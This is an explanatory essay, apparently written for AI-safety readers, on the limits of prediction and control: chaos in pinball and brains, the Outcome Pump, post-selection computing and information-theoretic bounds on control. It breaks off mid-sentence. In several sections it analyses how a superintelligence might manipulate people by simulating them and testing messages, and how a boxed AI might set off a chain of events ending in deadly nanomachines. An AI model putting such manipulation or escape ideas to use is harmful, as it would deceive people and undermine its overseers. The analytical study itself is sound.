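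Even perfect knowledge might not be enough. In quantum mechanics, the ball's state is a wave that gives the probability of finding it in each place. Heninger explains that the centre of this wave follows the ball's ordinary path, while its width grows at the same rate as the uncertainty in the calculation above. After enough bounces, the wave covers the whole board, and the theory gives only probabilities for where the ball will turn up. A deterministic theory underlying quantum mechanics, which some physicists hope for, would not necessarily help a forecaster. In Palmer's speculative version, the details below the Planck length become fixed only just before they affect anything larger.

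### From pinballs to people

Heninger and Johnson wrote about pinball as part of an investigation for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. One argument they examined was a kind of story they had heard but never found in writing. In it, a machine locked in a box says something to its keeper that makes him use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories building deadly nanomachines. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such arguments ridiculous, because at some point the plan would depend on something that no intelligence could predict.

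For this objection to work, small uncertainties have to grow large enough to affect human lives. Albrecht and Phillips try to show that this happens in every coin toss. In water and air, quantum uncertainty becomes dominant after about one collision between molecules. They argue that the random motion of molecules in our nerves makes the timing of a signal vary by about a millisecond, and that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to decide the toss. But their coin is only a centimetre wide and spins more than 600 times a second. At a more realistic 40 turns a second, the same timing error would change the rotation by only about 0.03 of a turn, so their conclusion depends heavily on how fast the coin spins. They also admit that they have probably neglected significant factors.

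The evidence about brains is also mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on everything from single nerve cells to traffic. Some of the clearest results come from the senses. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal recognises a smell.

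Researchers disagree about whether the normal electrical activity of the whole brain is chaotic or just noisy. An epileptic seizure is clearly chaotic, and observers lose one bit of information about it every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At half a second per bit, a forecast of the next minute would need measurements 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, times as precise as the forecast. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes the hypothesis that a healthy brain stays near the boundary between order and disorder because it can't do much that is useful on either side. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports an analysis by two neuroscientists who think chaos could help brains calculate probabilities.

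The main question is whether uncertainty keeps growing all the way from atoms to behaviour. If the brain is not chaotic at some intermediate scale, the random motion of molecules would average out there, and chaos at larger scales would amplify only disturbances from outside. AI Impacts thinks uncertainty is likely to grow at every scale in at least some parts of the brain in some circumstances, but says this is hard to show and that the answer was less clear than it had hoped.

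### Would chaos protect people from manipulation?

A superintelligent optimiser might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation, and sending the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. It infers that people are probably harder to "hack" than some writers assume, and that the limit on persuasion may be fairly low. These claims are tentative. AI Impacts calls its list of arguments a springboard for discussion, and suggests comparing them with the most effective brainwashing people have managed, which it had not yet done.

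A simulation can be useful even if it doesn't match the person for long. Suppose a machine runs 1,000 slightly different copies, and 900 of them agree to a request in one wording while only 400 agree to another. The first wording is the better choice, although no single copy shows what the person will do. This method would fail if the proportions changed unpredictably, which AI Impacts thinks is possible. Still, confidence tricksters manage without a model of anyone's neurons, by relying on what people generally do and watching how the victim reacts.

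AI Impacts also concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. Its evidence about intermediate scales doesn't support a conclusion that strong, but a manipulator who wants someone to sign a contract doesn't need complete control.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Chaos limits people as well as machines, but it doesn't make ambitious plans impossible, since people have landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox. To show that a superintelligence could do little more than people can, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found most of what is predictable in the world. Chaos theory doesn't show this, and the steady growth of human knowledge suggests that they haven't.

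Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps more with short-term tasks than with long-term ones, where even the best planners have to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people aided by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, since people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. The Swedish figures may only mean that chief executives need other qualities too, such as charisma.

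The number of bounces that can be predicted also has little to do with how well anyone can play pinball. The LessWrong commenter who called Heninger's argument a non sequitur asked what would have changed if the limit had been 120 bounces, or 1,200. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back, so they rarely need to predict more than one shot. Heninger points out that this makes the game boring, and guesses that designers added ramps that release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

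Engineers avoid chaos in a similar way, by putting trains on rails and designing roads to keep traffic flowing. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner would have reason to do this, because a less chaotic world is easier to plan for. A powerful optimiser might therefore make the world more predictable instead of getting better at predicting it.

### What stays predictable

A forecaster can often predict the average behaviour of a chaotic system without predicting its details. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, a question on LessWrong, is about whether moving a single atom by 10⁻¹⁰ metres could change which half of a one-metre cube of argon has more atoms 20 seconds later. The cube contains 6 × 10²³ atoms. One commenter estimated that the disturbance would have its full effect within about 0.2 seconds, so predicting the exact number of atoms in each half would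 be hopeless.

But the difference between the halves would be minute. If each atom is equally likely to be in either half, the number in one half typically differs from the average by about

√(6 × 10²³) / 2 ≈ 4 × 10¹¹

which is roughly one part in a trillion. Anyone can therefore predict that the two halves will hold almost exactly the same amount of gas. Whether the box is predictable depends on what the forecaster wants to know, and few practical plans depend on which half has slightly more atoms.

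Some systems don't have averages that are easy to predict. Heninger and Johnson distinguish *non-stationary* chaos, in which the statistics change unpredictably, from *multistable* chaos, in which the system can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts. In markets, traders who discover a pattern exploit it until it disappears. A superintelligence could find patterns that people have missed in all these systems, but chaos would still prevent it from predicting some details.

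### Controlling instead of predicting

An agent that can act on a chaotic system while it is running has much less need for a long forecast. Suppose a camera measures the pinball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet corrects its path after every bounce. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disk, before the camera and magnet reduce it to a tenth again. They could keep the ball among the disks for 1,000 bounces or a million, as long as each measurement supplies at least as much information as a bounce destroys. Without corrections, 12 bounces require a precision a million times finer. Few activities other than pinball have rules against such corrections.

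Sometimes control requires no measurement at all. A pendulum balanced upside down will normally fall, because any small tilt grows exponentially. It stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough. For a weight on a light rod of length l, the condition is

(a × ω)² > 2 × g × l

where a is how far the pivot moves each way, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves 1 centimetre each way needs about 32 vibrations per second. The motor doesn't know which way the pendulum is leaning. A single pendulum of this kind is unstable rather than chaotic, but fast vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which is chaotic when it swings freely.

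AI Impacts sets two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to make the same kind of small changes as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and make them faster than the uncertainty grows. A magnet and a fast camera meet both conditions for a pinball. Cloud seeding gives people partial control of the weather, but they would have to adjust the seeding every day. If molecular noise does affect human behaviour, complete control of a brain would require very precise changes inside it more than once a second, which conversation can't provide.

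AI Impacts concludes that its argument may be weaker than it first appears. It is hard to prove that complicated systems are chaotic, and not all chaotic systems are truly unpredictable. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and in some circumstances they can choose which pattern it follows.

The machine in the box acts once and then depends on every later event going as planned. A superintelligence can't solve this problem by thinking harder, because each extra step in the chain of events requires more precise knowledge of the present. But a machine that can keep talking to its keeper only has to predict the next reply well enough to choose what to say after it.

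## What could a machine achieve by selecting outcomes without thinking?

A planner has to predict which action will work, but the *Outcome Pump* that Yudkowsky imagined in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) predicts nothing. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless its user's chosen condition comes true. If the user chooses heads and tosses a coin, the coin lands heads. The pump has sensors and some pattern-matching software, but no mind, and it never works out how to make the condition come true. In the story, physicists say that any future containing a reset is inconsistent and never happens, so the user sees a single, successful toss.

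Keeping only the runs of a random process that end in a chosen way is called *post-selection*. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. Let P(o) be the probability of an outcome o without the pump, and r(o) the chance that the pump resets time after it. A run then ends in o and survives with probability P(o) × (1 − r(o)). All other runs start again with the same chances, so the final probability of o is

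P′(o) = P(o) × (1 − r(o)) / Σ P(x) × (1 − r(x))

where the sum covers every possible outcome x. In other words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times the chance of no reset.

In Yudkowsky's example, there is a 99% chance of a reset if a coin lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails. The probability of heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the probability of tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

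He also imagines a mysterious machine that spits out money. The chance that the pump doesn't reset is the payout in dollars divided by a billion, so one in 100 million $10 payouts survives, and one in 10 million $100 payouts. The pump therefore multiplies the odds of $100 against $10 by ten. If the machine normally pays $10 a thousand times as often as $100, it will still pay $10 a hundred times as often with the pump switched on. Resetting 90% of $10 payouts and no $100 payouts would have the same effect on those odds, because they depend only on the ratio between the two chances of survival. But $100 payouts would then always survive, so the pump couldn't favour $1,000 over them. Yudkowsky's much smaller chances let the user favour larger payouts, up to $1 billion, without knowing the most that the machine can pay.

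### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The user identifies her to the pump with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

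The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which almost guarantees a reset if the user presses it. This selects against pressing the button rather than against regret, so the pump can leave the user either happy or unable to reach the button. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, because the rescuer shares the user's values. The pump selects outcomes only by the condition the user sets, so that condition would have to cover everything that matters about the rescue, including the mother's health, her state of mind and perhaps the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks a complete description of human values would be finite but long.

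In May 2024 he added a note because people were citing the post as a prediction that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand. He says he never claimed this and points out that the pump isn't an AI. The post is about how much information human values contain, which matters to anyone who has to make an AI want the right things.

The pump also leaves the relative odds of different routes to the condition unchanged if they all have the same chance of a reset. An ingenious rescue that almost never happens therefore remains less likely than a common accident that also gets the mother out.

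### Are only improbable wishes dangerous?

One LessWrong commenter used this fact to argue against Yudkowsky that the pump should normally produce a rescue, because people leave burning buildings with rescuers far more often than explosions throw them out. The commenter compared the pump to a *quantilizer*, a proposed AI design that picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions instead of looking for the best one. Asking for the mother to be 100 metres away within five seconds might cause something bizarre, but allowing 20 minutes would probably save her.

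Invented numbers can show what the objection depends on. Suppose that without the pump, the mother has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a rescue that takes her 50 metres from the centre, and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an explosion that throws her 100 metres. Otherwise she stays inside, 10 metres from the centre.

| Chance that a run survives | She stays inside | Rescue | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
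| Proportional to her distance | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Ten times higher for every 10 metres | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Zero within 30 metres, the same everywhere beyond | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The second rule is too weak to help. The third is strong enough, but it favours extreme distances so heavily that an explosion becomes almost certain. The last rule works because it treats 50 metres as no worse than 100.

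If a simple condition like the last one has probability p without the pump, then requiring it can multiply the probability of any disaster by at most 1/p. Requiring a 1-in-1,000 event can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 1 in 1,000. If the required event is one in a billion, this limit offers almost no protection.

The replies in the thread mostly concerned where the probabilities come from. The commenter's figures describe fires in general, but the pump reruns one particular fire from the moment the user switches the pump on. If every rerun were exactly the same, as in a deterministic world, the pump would either succeed at once or keep resetting until it broke. It needs real randomness, and a single fire may have little. If the nearest fire engine is half an hour away, a rescue within five minutes might be so improbable that stranger events are more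 likely.

Nobody in the thread could say what those events would be. One participant guessed that the pump would favour whatever moved atoms the least, such as slight local heating that set off a chain reaction. Others thought it more likely that the sensors would malfunction, or that a firefighter would decide to come earlier, because small changes have large effects in electronics and brains. This dispute led Thomas Kwa to ask *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* For the pump, the answer depends partly on whether such small disturbances can change human decisions, which remains unclear.

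Another participant argued that if a device draws its outcomes from a bizarre distribution, the device is at fault, not the wish. The reply was that physics is a bizarre distribution by human standards, and that a powerful AI would also face constraints from physics.

The commenter is right that some wishes are safe, or at least not much more dangerous than ordinary life. But people have little use for a pump when what they want is likely to happen anyway. One reader would still have used the pump if the mother had no other hope, since even a risky wish might improve her chances.

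### When the pump breaks

Yudkowsky adds that if the user asks for something too unlikely, the time machine will suffer a mechanical failure before it happens. Suppose that in each run the target occurs with probability p, the pump breaks with probability e, and otherwise time resets. The chance that the target comes first is

p + (1 − p − e) × p + (1 − p − e)² × p + … = p / (p + e)

If e is one in a billion, the pump delivers a one-in-a-million outcome 99.9% of the time, a one-in-a-billion outcome half the time and a one-in-a-trillion outcome only 0.1% of the time. It is therefore reliable up to about log₂(1/e) = 30 bits of optimisation. This is because the pump lasts for a billion runs on average, which is about enough random attempts to find a one-in-a-billion outcome. Making the pump a thousand times more reliable adds only 10 bits.

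Faulty sensors lower the limit further. If they wrongly report success once in a million runs, a request for a one-in-a-billion outcome will nearly always end in a false report. The pump stops because its condition appears to be true, and the user may not notice the error.

A pump that never broke and had perfect sensors could produce any outcome with a probability above zero, so no physical optimiser could achieve more. If the pump can't produce a perpetual motion machine, for example, a superintelligence can't either. But this limit is extremely high, because quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability to many things that never happen in practice.

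A pump that can break does not set such a ceiling, because a thinking agent can easily do better. A monkey hitting keys at random on a typewriter with 26 letters and a space bar has a 1 in 387 million chance of typing a given six-letter word. A pump with a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking would get that word 72% of the time, but a given seven-letter word less than 9% of the time. A human typist can copy out a page of 2,000 characters, which would take about 9,500 bits to select from random typing.

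The user can get round the limit by dividing the task. The pump succeeds about 0.1% of the time if the user asks for 40 heads in a single run, but 99.8% of the time if the user asks for 20 heads, keeps them, and then asks for another 20. This works because the user knows that 20 heads are halfway to 40. With a scientific discovery, it is much harder to know which partial results to keep, and the user would have to supply that knowledge.

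### What the number of bits leaves out

*How to measure optimisation power* objects that the formula from *Measuring Optimization Power* isn't fully rigorous, because it is unclear what counts as a random try. A try is clearly defined for the pump, as a rerun of history from the same moment. For other optimisers, someone has to choose what to compare the outcome with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a default distribution, which could describe what we expect if we do nothing or take some standard action.

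The choice can change the answer greatly. Getting a page of good English from the monkey would take thousands of bits. If a novelist is at the typewriter instead, the page may need hardly any help from the pump, because the pump reruns a history that already includes the novelist's skill. A pump in a world full of intelligent people can therefore achieve much more than 30 bits would suggest, without doing any thinking itself.

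The number of bits also depends on which outcomes the optimiser preferred. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, but only a sequence that someone wanted counts as 30 bits of optimisation. An observer could invent a preference to fit any result, so Yudkowsky requires that the supposed preference make later events easier to predict, by more than enough to justify the extra assumption.

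Early readers complained that the formula leaves out the number of attempts. A pump that needs a billion runs and a typist who needs one can both score 30 bits. One reader later separated power, the effect on the world, from effort, which depends on how the search works. To compare efforts, we have to ask how much computation a problem requires.

### What post-selection can compute

A computer with a perfect pump attached could solve hard problems without a clever algorithm. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example of a formula with many true-or-false variables. The computer sets the variables at random, and post-selection keeps only the runs that make the formula true. *Computational Complexity of Some Quantum Theories in 1+1 Dimensions* (2015) describes this as computing with free retries.

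The same trick might work without time travel. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result happens in some branch of reality. One LessWrong commenter imagined a machine that destroys the Earth, killing everyone on it, in every branch where the condition fails, so that the only surviving observers see the condition met. Aaronson uses the name *anthropic computing* for schemes that make our existence depend on what a computer produces.

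Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, n. If the work grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the problem takes *polynomial time* and is usually manageable. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the problem soon becomes impractical to solve as n increases. The class *NP* contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find, such as very large sudoku puzzles. A logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10³⁰ possible settings, but a computer can check almost instantly whether any one of them makes the formula true.

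The class *PP* contains problems that amount to a majority vote, such as whether at least half of all the settings of a formula's variables make it true. Finding one setting that makes it true doesn't answer this, and sampling settings at random doesn't either, because the majority could depend on a single setting out of 10³⁰. Aaronson proved that the problems a quantum computer with post-selection can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PP.

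His method relies on *amplitudes*, the numbers that quantum mechanics assigns to possible results. The probability of a result is the square of its amplitude, but the amplitude can be negative. Suppose that s of the N settings make the formula true.

1. The computer evaluates the formula for all the settings in superposition. Post-selection leaves one quantum bit whose amplitudes for 0 and 1 are in the ratio N − s to s.
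2. The computer combines this bit with a second one and post-selects again, which leaves amplitudes in the ratio s to k × (N − 2s)/√2. The programmer can choose any positive k.
3. If fewer than half the settings are true, N − 2s is positive, and some k makes the two amplitudes nearly equal. A test for equal amplitudes then succeeds at least 97% of the time. If at least half are true, N − 2s is zero or negative, and the test never succeeds more than 50% of the time.
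4. The computer doesn't know the right k, so it tries a series of values, each double the last, and repeats the test for each.

With 8 settings and k = 2, for example, 3 true settings give amplitudes in the ratio 3 to 2.83, and the test succeeds 99.9% of the time. If 5 are true, the ratio is 5 to −2.83, and the test succeeds 7% of the time. The method can magnify even a majority of one because post-selection can discard nearly all the runs. Ordinary randomised computers can't use negative amplitudes, and post-selection seems to give them less power than it gives quantum computers.

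### Computing with a time loop

A *closed timelike curve* is a path through space and time that leads back to its own past. Some solutions to Einstein's equations contain such loops, but nobody knows whether the loops can exist. In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that the probabilities of what comes out of a loop must match the probabilities of what went in. Suppose you go back and kill your grandfather if you are born. This is consistent if you are born with probability one half, because you then kill him with probability one half, and so you are born with probability one half.

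This rule would make searching easy, as Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A program takes a number and returns it unchanged if that number solves the problem. Otherwise, the program returns the next number, or 0 if it was given the last one. The time loop feeds the program's output back as its input. If the candidates are 0 to 3 and only 2 is a solution, 0 comes out as 1, 1 as 2, and 3 as 0. Only 2 comes out unchanged, so the loop has to contain 2, even though nobody searched for it.

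In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) proved that computers with Deutsch's loops can efficiently solve exactly the problems in *PSPACE*, which are those an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether White can force a win in Go on an n × n board within n² moves. An ordinary computer can examine one line of play after another using the same memory, but each line takes additional time.

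In the proof, each trip round the loop performs a single step of a long computation, rather than running the whole computation and sending the answer back. The loop carries a snapshot of the computer's memory and one extra bit for the answer. At the last step, the program writes the true answer in the extra bit and returns to the first snapshot. A wrong answer would be corrected there and never reappear, so the only consistent possibility is an even mixture of all the snapshots, each with the right answer. A quantum computer in the loop would have no advantage over an ordinary one.

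The Outcome Pump resembles a rival theory of time travel by Seth Lloyd and colleagues, which is based on post-selection and would let a computer quickly solve problems in the class PP. Most researchers believe that PP is larger than NP and smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved that even PSPACE contains a problem an ordinary computer can't solve in polynomial time. An ordinary computer could solve every problem in these classes given enough time, so neither device could solve Turing's halting problem. Aaronson thinks fast solutions to the hardest problems in NP are so physically implausible that he proposes their impossibility as a physical principle.

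He also reports a suggestion from the philosopher Tim Maudlin that time loops might exist without giving computers this power. An asteroid might hit the computer, or it might fail in some other way, because that would be the easiest way to avoid a contradiction. Yudkowsky's pump has the same weakness. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking in each run, it could search only about a billion candidates for a single solution. A laptop testing a million per second could do that in 17 minutes.

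To find the only solution to a formula with 100 variables, the pump would need a chance of breaking well below 10⁻³⁰ per run. Aaronson and Watrous show that error correction can protect a computer in a time loop from small faults in its components, but error correction wouldn't protect it from an asteroid strike.

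## How much could it steer for each bit it observes?

The Outcome Pump reruns history until chance produces the outcome its user chose. An agent that can observe may get an equally improbable outcome in a single run. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now known as *Maxwell's demon*, that guards a door between two containers of gas. It lets fast molecules pass to the right and slow ones to the left, so the right side warms and the left side cools. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, although the demon has done no work on the gas. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a system's exact state.

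*Do-Divergence*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes a simpler demon that gathers all the molecules in the right half of the box. Each molecule has an even chance of being there anyway, so this amounts to one bit of selection per molecule. For a litre of air, that is about 2.4 × 10²² bits, or three billion terabytes. Letting the air spread out again would yield about 70 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight seven metres.

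### What does a bit cost?

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box whose walls stay at a temperature T.

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and observes which half contains the molecule.
2. It puts a piston in the empty half and removes the partition.
3. The molecule pushes the piston back until it has the whole box to itself again, taking heat from the walls as it does so.

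The average force on the piston gives the work from one cycle:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

where the volume V goes from half the box to the whole box, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the work is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is the most that one bit of information can earn the demon. Without the observation, it would put the piston on the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average.

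Szilard thought that observing the molecule must produce enough entropy to save the second law. The accepted explanation now is that the entropy comes from erasing the record of the observation. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, but the underlying laws of physics never merge two states, so the distinction between them has to pass into the surroundings. In 1982 Charles Bennett argued that observing the molecule requires no minimum amount of energy in principle, but leaves a record in the demon's memory of which half the molecule was in. To start the next cycle in the same condition, the demon has to erase that record, which takes at least as much work as the engine produced.

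A demon with a large blank memory can postpone releasing heat by filling the memory instead of erasing it, so blank memory works as a kind of fuel. The heat is tiny for ordinary purposes, since erasing a gigabyte at room temperature has to release only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in 1999 that Landauer's argument was circular. As *Do-Divergence* describes the objection, he assumed the second law and worked out how much heat must be released per bit to preserve it. If so, his principle is consistent with the second law but gives no independent reason to believe that a demon can't break it. *Do-Divergence* accepts that the principle seems correct in practice and offers a theorem that doesn't assume the second law. The theorem shows that a demon needs at least *n* bits of information to put *n* molecules on one side. It doesn't show that any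 heat must be released for those bits, so the objection to Landauer's derivation remains.

### Controllers with and without sensors

Engineers have a version of the demon's problem that doesn't depend on heat or molecules. A controller acts on a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, to keep its state within narrow limits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that the information a controller gathers limits how much it can reduce the system's entropy:

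ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C)

The terms are as follows.

- X is the system's state before the controller acts, and X′ is its state afterwards.
- H(X) is the entropy of X in bits, −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.
- ΔH is the reduction the controller achieves, H(X) − H(X′).
- C is the controller's own state, which decides what it does.
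- I(X; C) is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that C reveals about X.
- ΔH(blind) is the largest reduction that any controller with the same actions could achieve without observing X.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, compares the two terms on the right to two ways of keeping out noise. Earplugs work whatever the noise is, so their effect belongs to the blind term. Noise-cancelling headphones produce the inverse of the sound, which requires information about it.

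In the simplest case the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A controller that can't observe the bit can't reduce its entropy, because the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not it is flipped. A controller that reads the bit and flips it only when it is 1 always ends with 0. It has gained one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy, which is the most the limit allows.

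Now suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The final bit is then 1 whenever the sensor errs, so 0.47 bits of entropy remain. The controller has gained 0.53 bits of information and removed 0.53 bits of entropy. But if the bit initially had only a 5% chance of being 1, a controller that trusted this sensor would raise that chance to 10%. The sensor still provides some information, but the controller uses it badly and makes the system less predictable.

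If the controller also had a button that set the bit to 0 regardless of its previous value, it wouldn't need a sensor. The button would contribute one bit to the blind term. Pressing it would also erase the bit's previous value, and Touchette and Lloyd point out that by Landauer's principle the entropy must reappear in the controller or its surroundings.

The proof relies on the fact that a controller that has looked is in the same position as a blind controller that started out knowing more about the system. Whatever it sees, its action can therefore remove at most ΔH(blind) of the remaining uncertainty. Looking removes I(X; C) on average, so the total average reduction is at most ΔH(blind) + I(X; C).

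This argument doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so a cleverer controller is still subject to the limit. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) stresses this advantage of information-based limits over older ones, which usually assumed simple linear controllers. The newer limits also cover controllers that use deep learning.

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd tested the limit on a simulated chaotic system. In one setting, uncertainty grew by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, so a controller that measured only which interval the system was in could at best confine it to a region about 1.5 times as wide as that interval. The simulated controller came close to this limit. When its sensor added random noise instead, the controller fell well short because it mixed up states that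 needed different corrections.

### Is each observed bit worth at most one bit?

Touchette and Lloyd summarised their result by saying that each bit of information can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what could be removed without it, which is easy to misread. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and the player tries to guess it. If the guess is right, the string becomes 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. The player wants the final string to have as little entropy as possible. The table shows the best results for a player who sees the first few digits before guessing.

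| Digits seen | Entropy of the final string | Removed by the latest digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits | – |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |

The fifth digit removes almost three bits of entropy, and the first removes less than a tenth of a bit. The theorem limits only the total, which is 5 bits here. Since ΔH(blind) is 1 bit in this game, the limit for a player who sees all five digits is 6 bits.

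The blind term can also be misleading, because it doesn't measure what a blind controller could do in the same situation. Suppose that a wrong guess now replaces the string with a random one other than 00000, and that the player has narrowed the string down to two equally likely options. A blind guess is right half the time and leaves 3.48 bits of entropy. One more bit of information guarantees a correct guess and leaves none, so observing that bit lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits.

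The theorem still holds, because ΔH(blind) is the best blind result from *any* starting point, as Touchette and Lloyd made explicit in 2004. In the new game, that best result is zero, which a player gets by knowing the string from the start. The player who looks reduces the entropy from 1 bit to none, which equals the limit of 0 + 1 bits.

### Having enough responses

Information is useless to a controller that can't act on it. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated this in 1956 as the *law of requisite variety*, which he summarised as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the controller's response stays the same. Then a controller with R responses, facing D possible disturbances, must leave at least D/R possible outcomes.

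For example, a gust of wind pushes a drone sideways by a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 999, and the drone can push back by one of ten fixed distances. The best distances are 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900, which let the drone always return to between 0 and 99 centimetres from its course. That leaves 100 possible positions, and even a superintelligence that knew the gust's exact strength would need an eleventh response to reduce that number.

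Ashby's law follows from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem in cases like this one. A fixed push moves every possible position of the drone by the same amount, so the blind term is zero. A choice among ten responses can't carry more than log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits of information about the gust, however much the drone's sensors collected. At least 10 − 3.3 = 6.7 bits of uncertainty must remain, equivalent to about 100 equally likely positions.

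In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends their result to regulators with imperfect knowledge. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem supports the more cautious inference that a controller must have had information about the system if it removes more entropy than any blind one could. The amount of information inferred this way can be much less than the controller had. In the guessing game, a player who sees four digits removes 2.17 bits of entropy, from which an onlooker can infer only 1.17 bits of information.

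### Entropy is not a goal

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, regardless of which ones anybody wants. The theorem therefore treats a driver who hits the same tree every evening the same as one who always parks in the garage, because both reduce the entropy of the car's final position to almost nothing. Some goals even require high entropy. For example, a poker player who always bluffs in the same situations is predictable and will lose money.

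Replacing entropy with a score for how good the outcome is doesn't fix this, because the blind term would then be the best score from any starting point, including the luckiest one. For someone trying to open a safe, the luckiest starting point is a world where the first combination they try is correct. The blind term would already equal a perfect score, so the limit would rule nothing out.

The theorem in *Do-Divergence* works better for goals because it compares a controller with a blind version of itself. The blind version starts from the same situation and takes each action as often as the controller does, but ignores its observations. Under the theorem, the divergence between their results is at most the mutual information between the controller's observations and its actions. This divergence is the extra log loss from predicting the controller's results as though it were blind.

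This gives a simple limit on success. If the controller always reaches its goal, and its blind version reaches it with probability p, then

log₂(1/p) ≤ I(observations; actions)

because sorting the outcomes into successes and failures can't increase the divergence. Someone who reads a random six-digit combination from a note opens the safe at the first attempt, while the same person trying combinations at random would have a one-in-a-million chance. They must therefore have used at least 20 bits from the note. By this measure, each observed bit can at most double the chance of a success that becomes certain.

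However, the limit applies only to improvement over the blind version. The crude program that beat AIXI at opening a safe already contained the combination, so its blind version would do just as well. Limiting what a superintelligence observes today therefore does not limit what it can do with what it already knows.

### What can one bit unlock?

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, conjectured in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* that observing *n* more bits allows at most *n* more bits of optimisation. He invited readers to prove or refute the conjecture.

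Wentworth measured optimisation by the range of outcomes an agent can choose between. Someone gives the agent a random goal, the agent acts, and an onlooker tries to work out the goal from the outcome. The amount of optimisation is the number of bits the onlooker can learn about the goal when the agent uses the best possible strategy. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits.

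His first example fits the conjecture. The outcome is 1 if the agent's action differs from a hidden random bit, and 0 if they match. A staircase light with a switch at each end works the same way. Someone who can see neither the light nor the other switch has no control over whether the light ends up on, which is zero bits of optimisation. Seeing the other switch gives them complete control, which is one bit.

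Wentworth then found a counterexample himself, with help from another reader's attempts. A random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million-bit message. An agent that doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of getting a message through, so its optimisation is about

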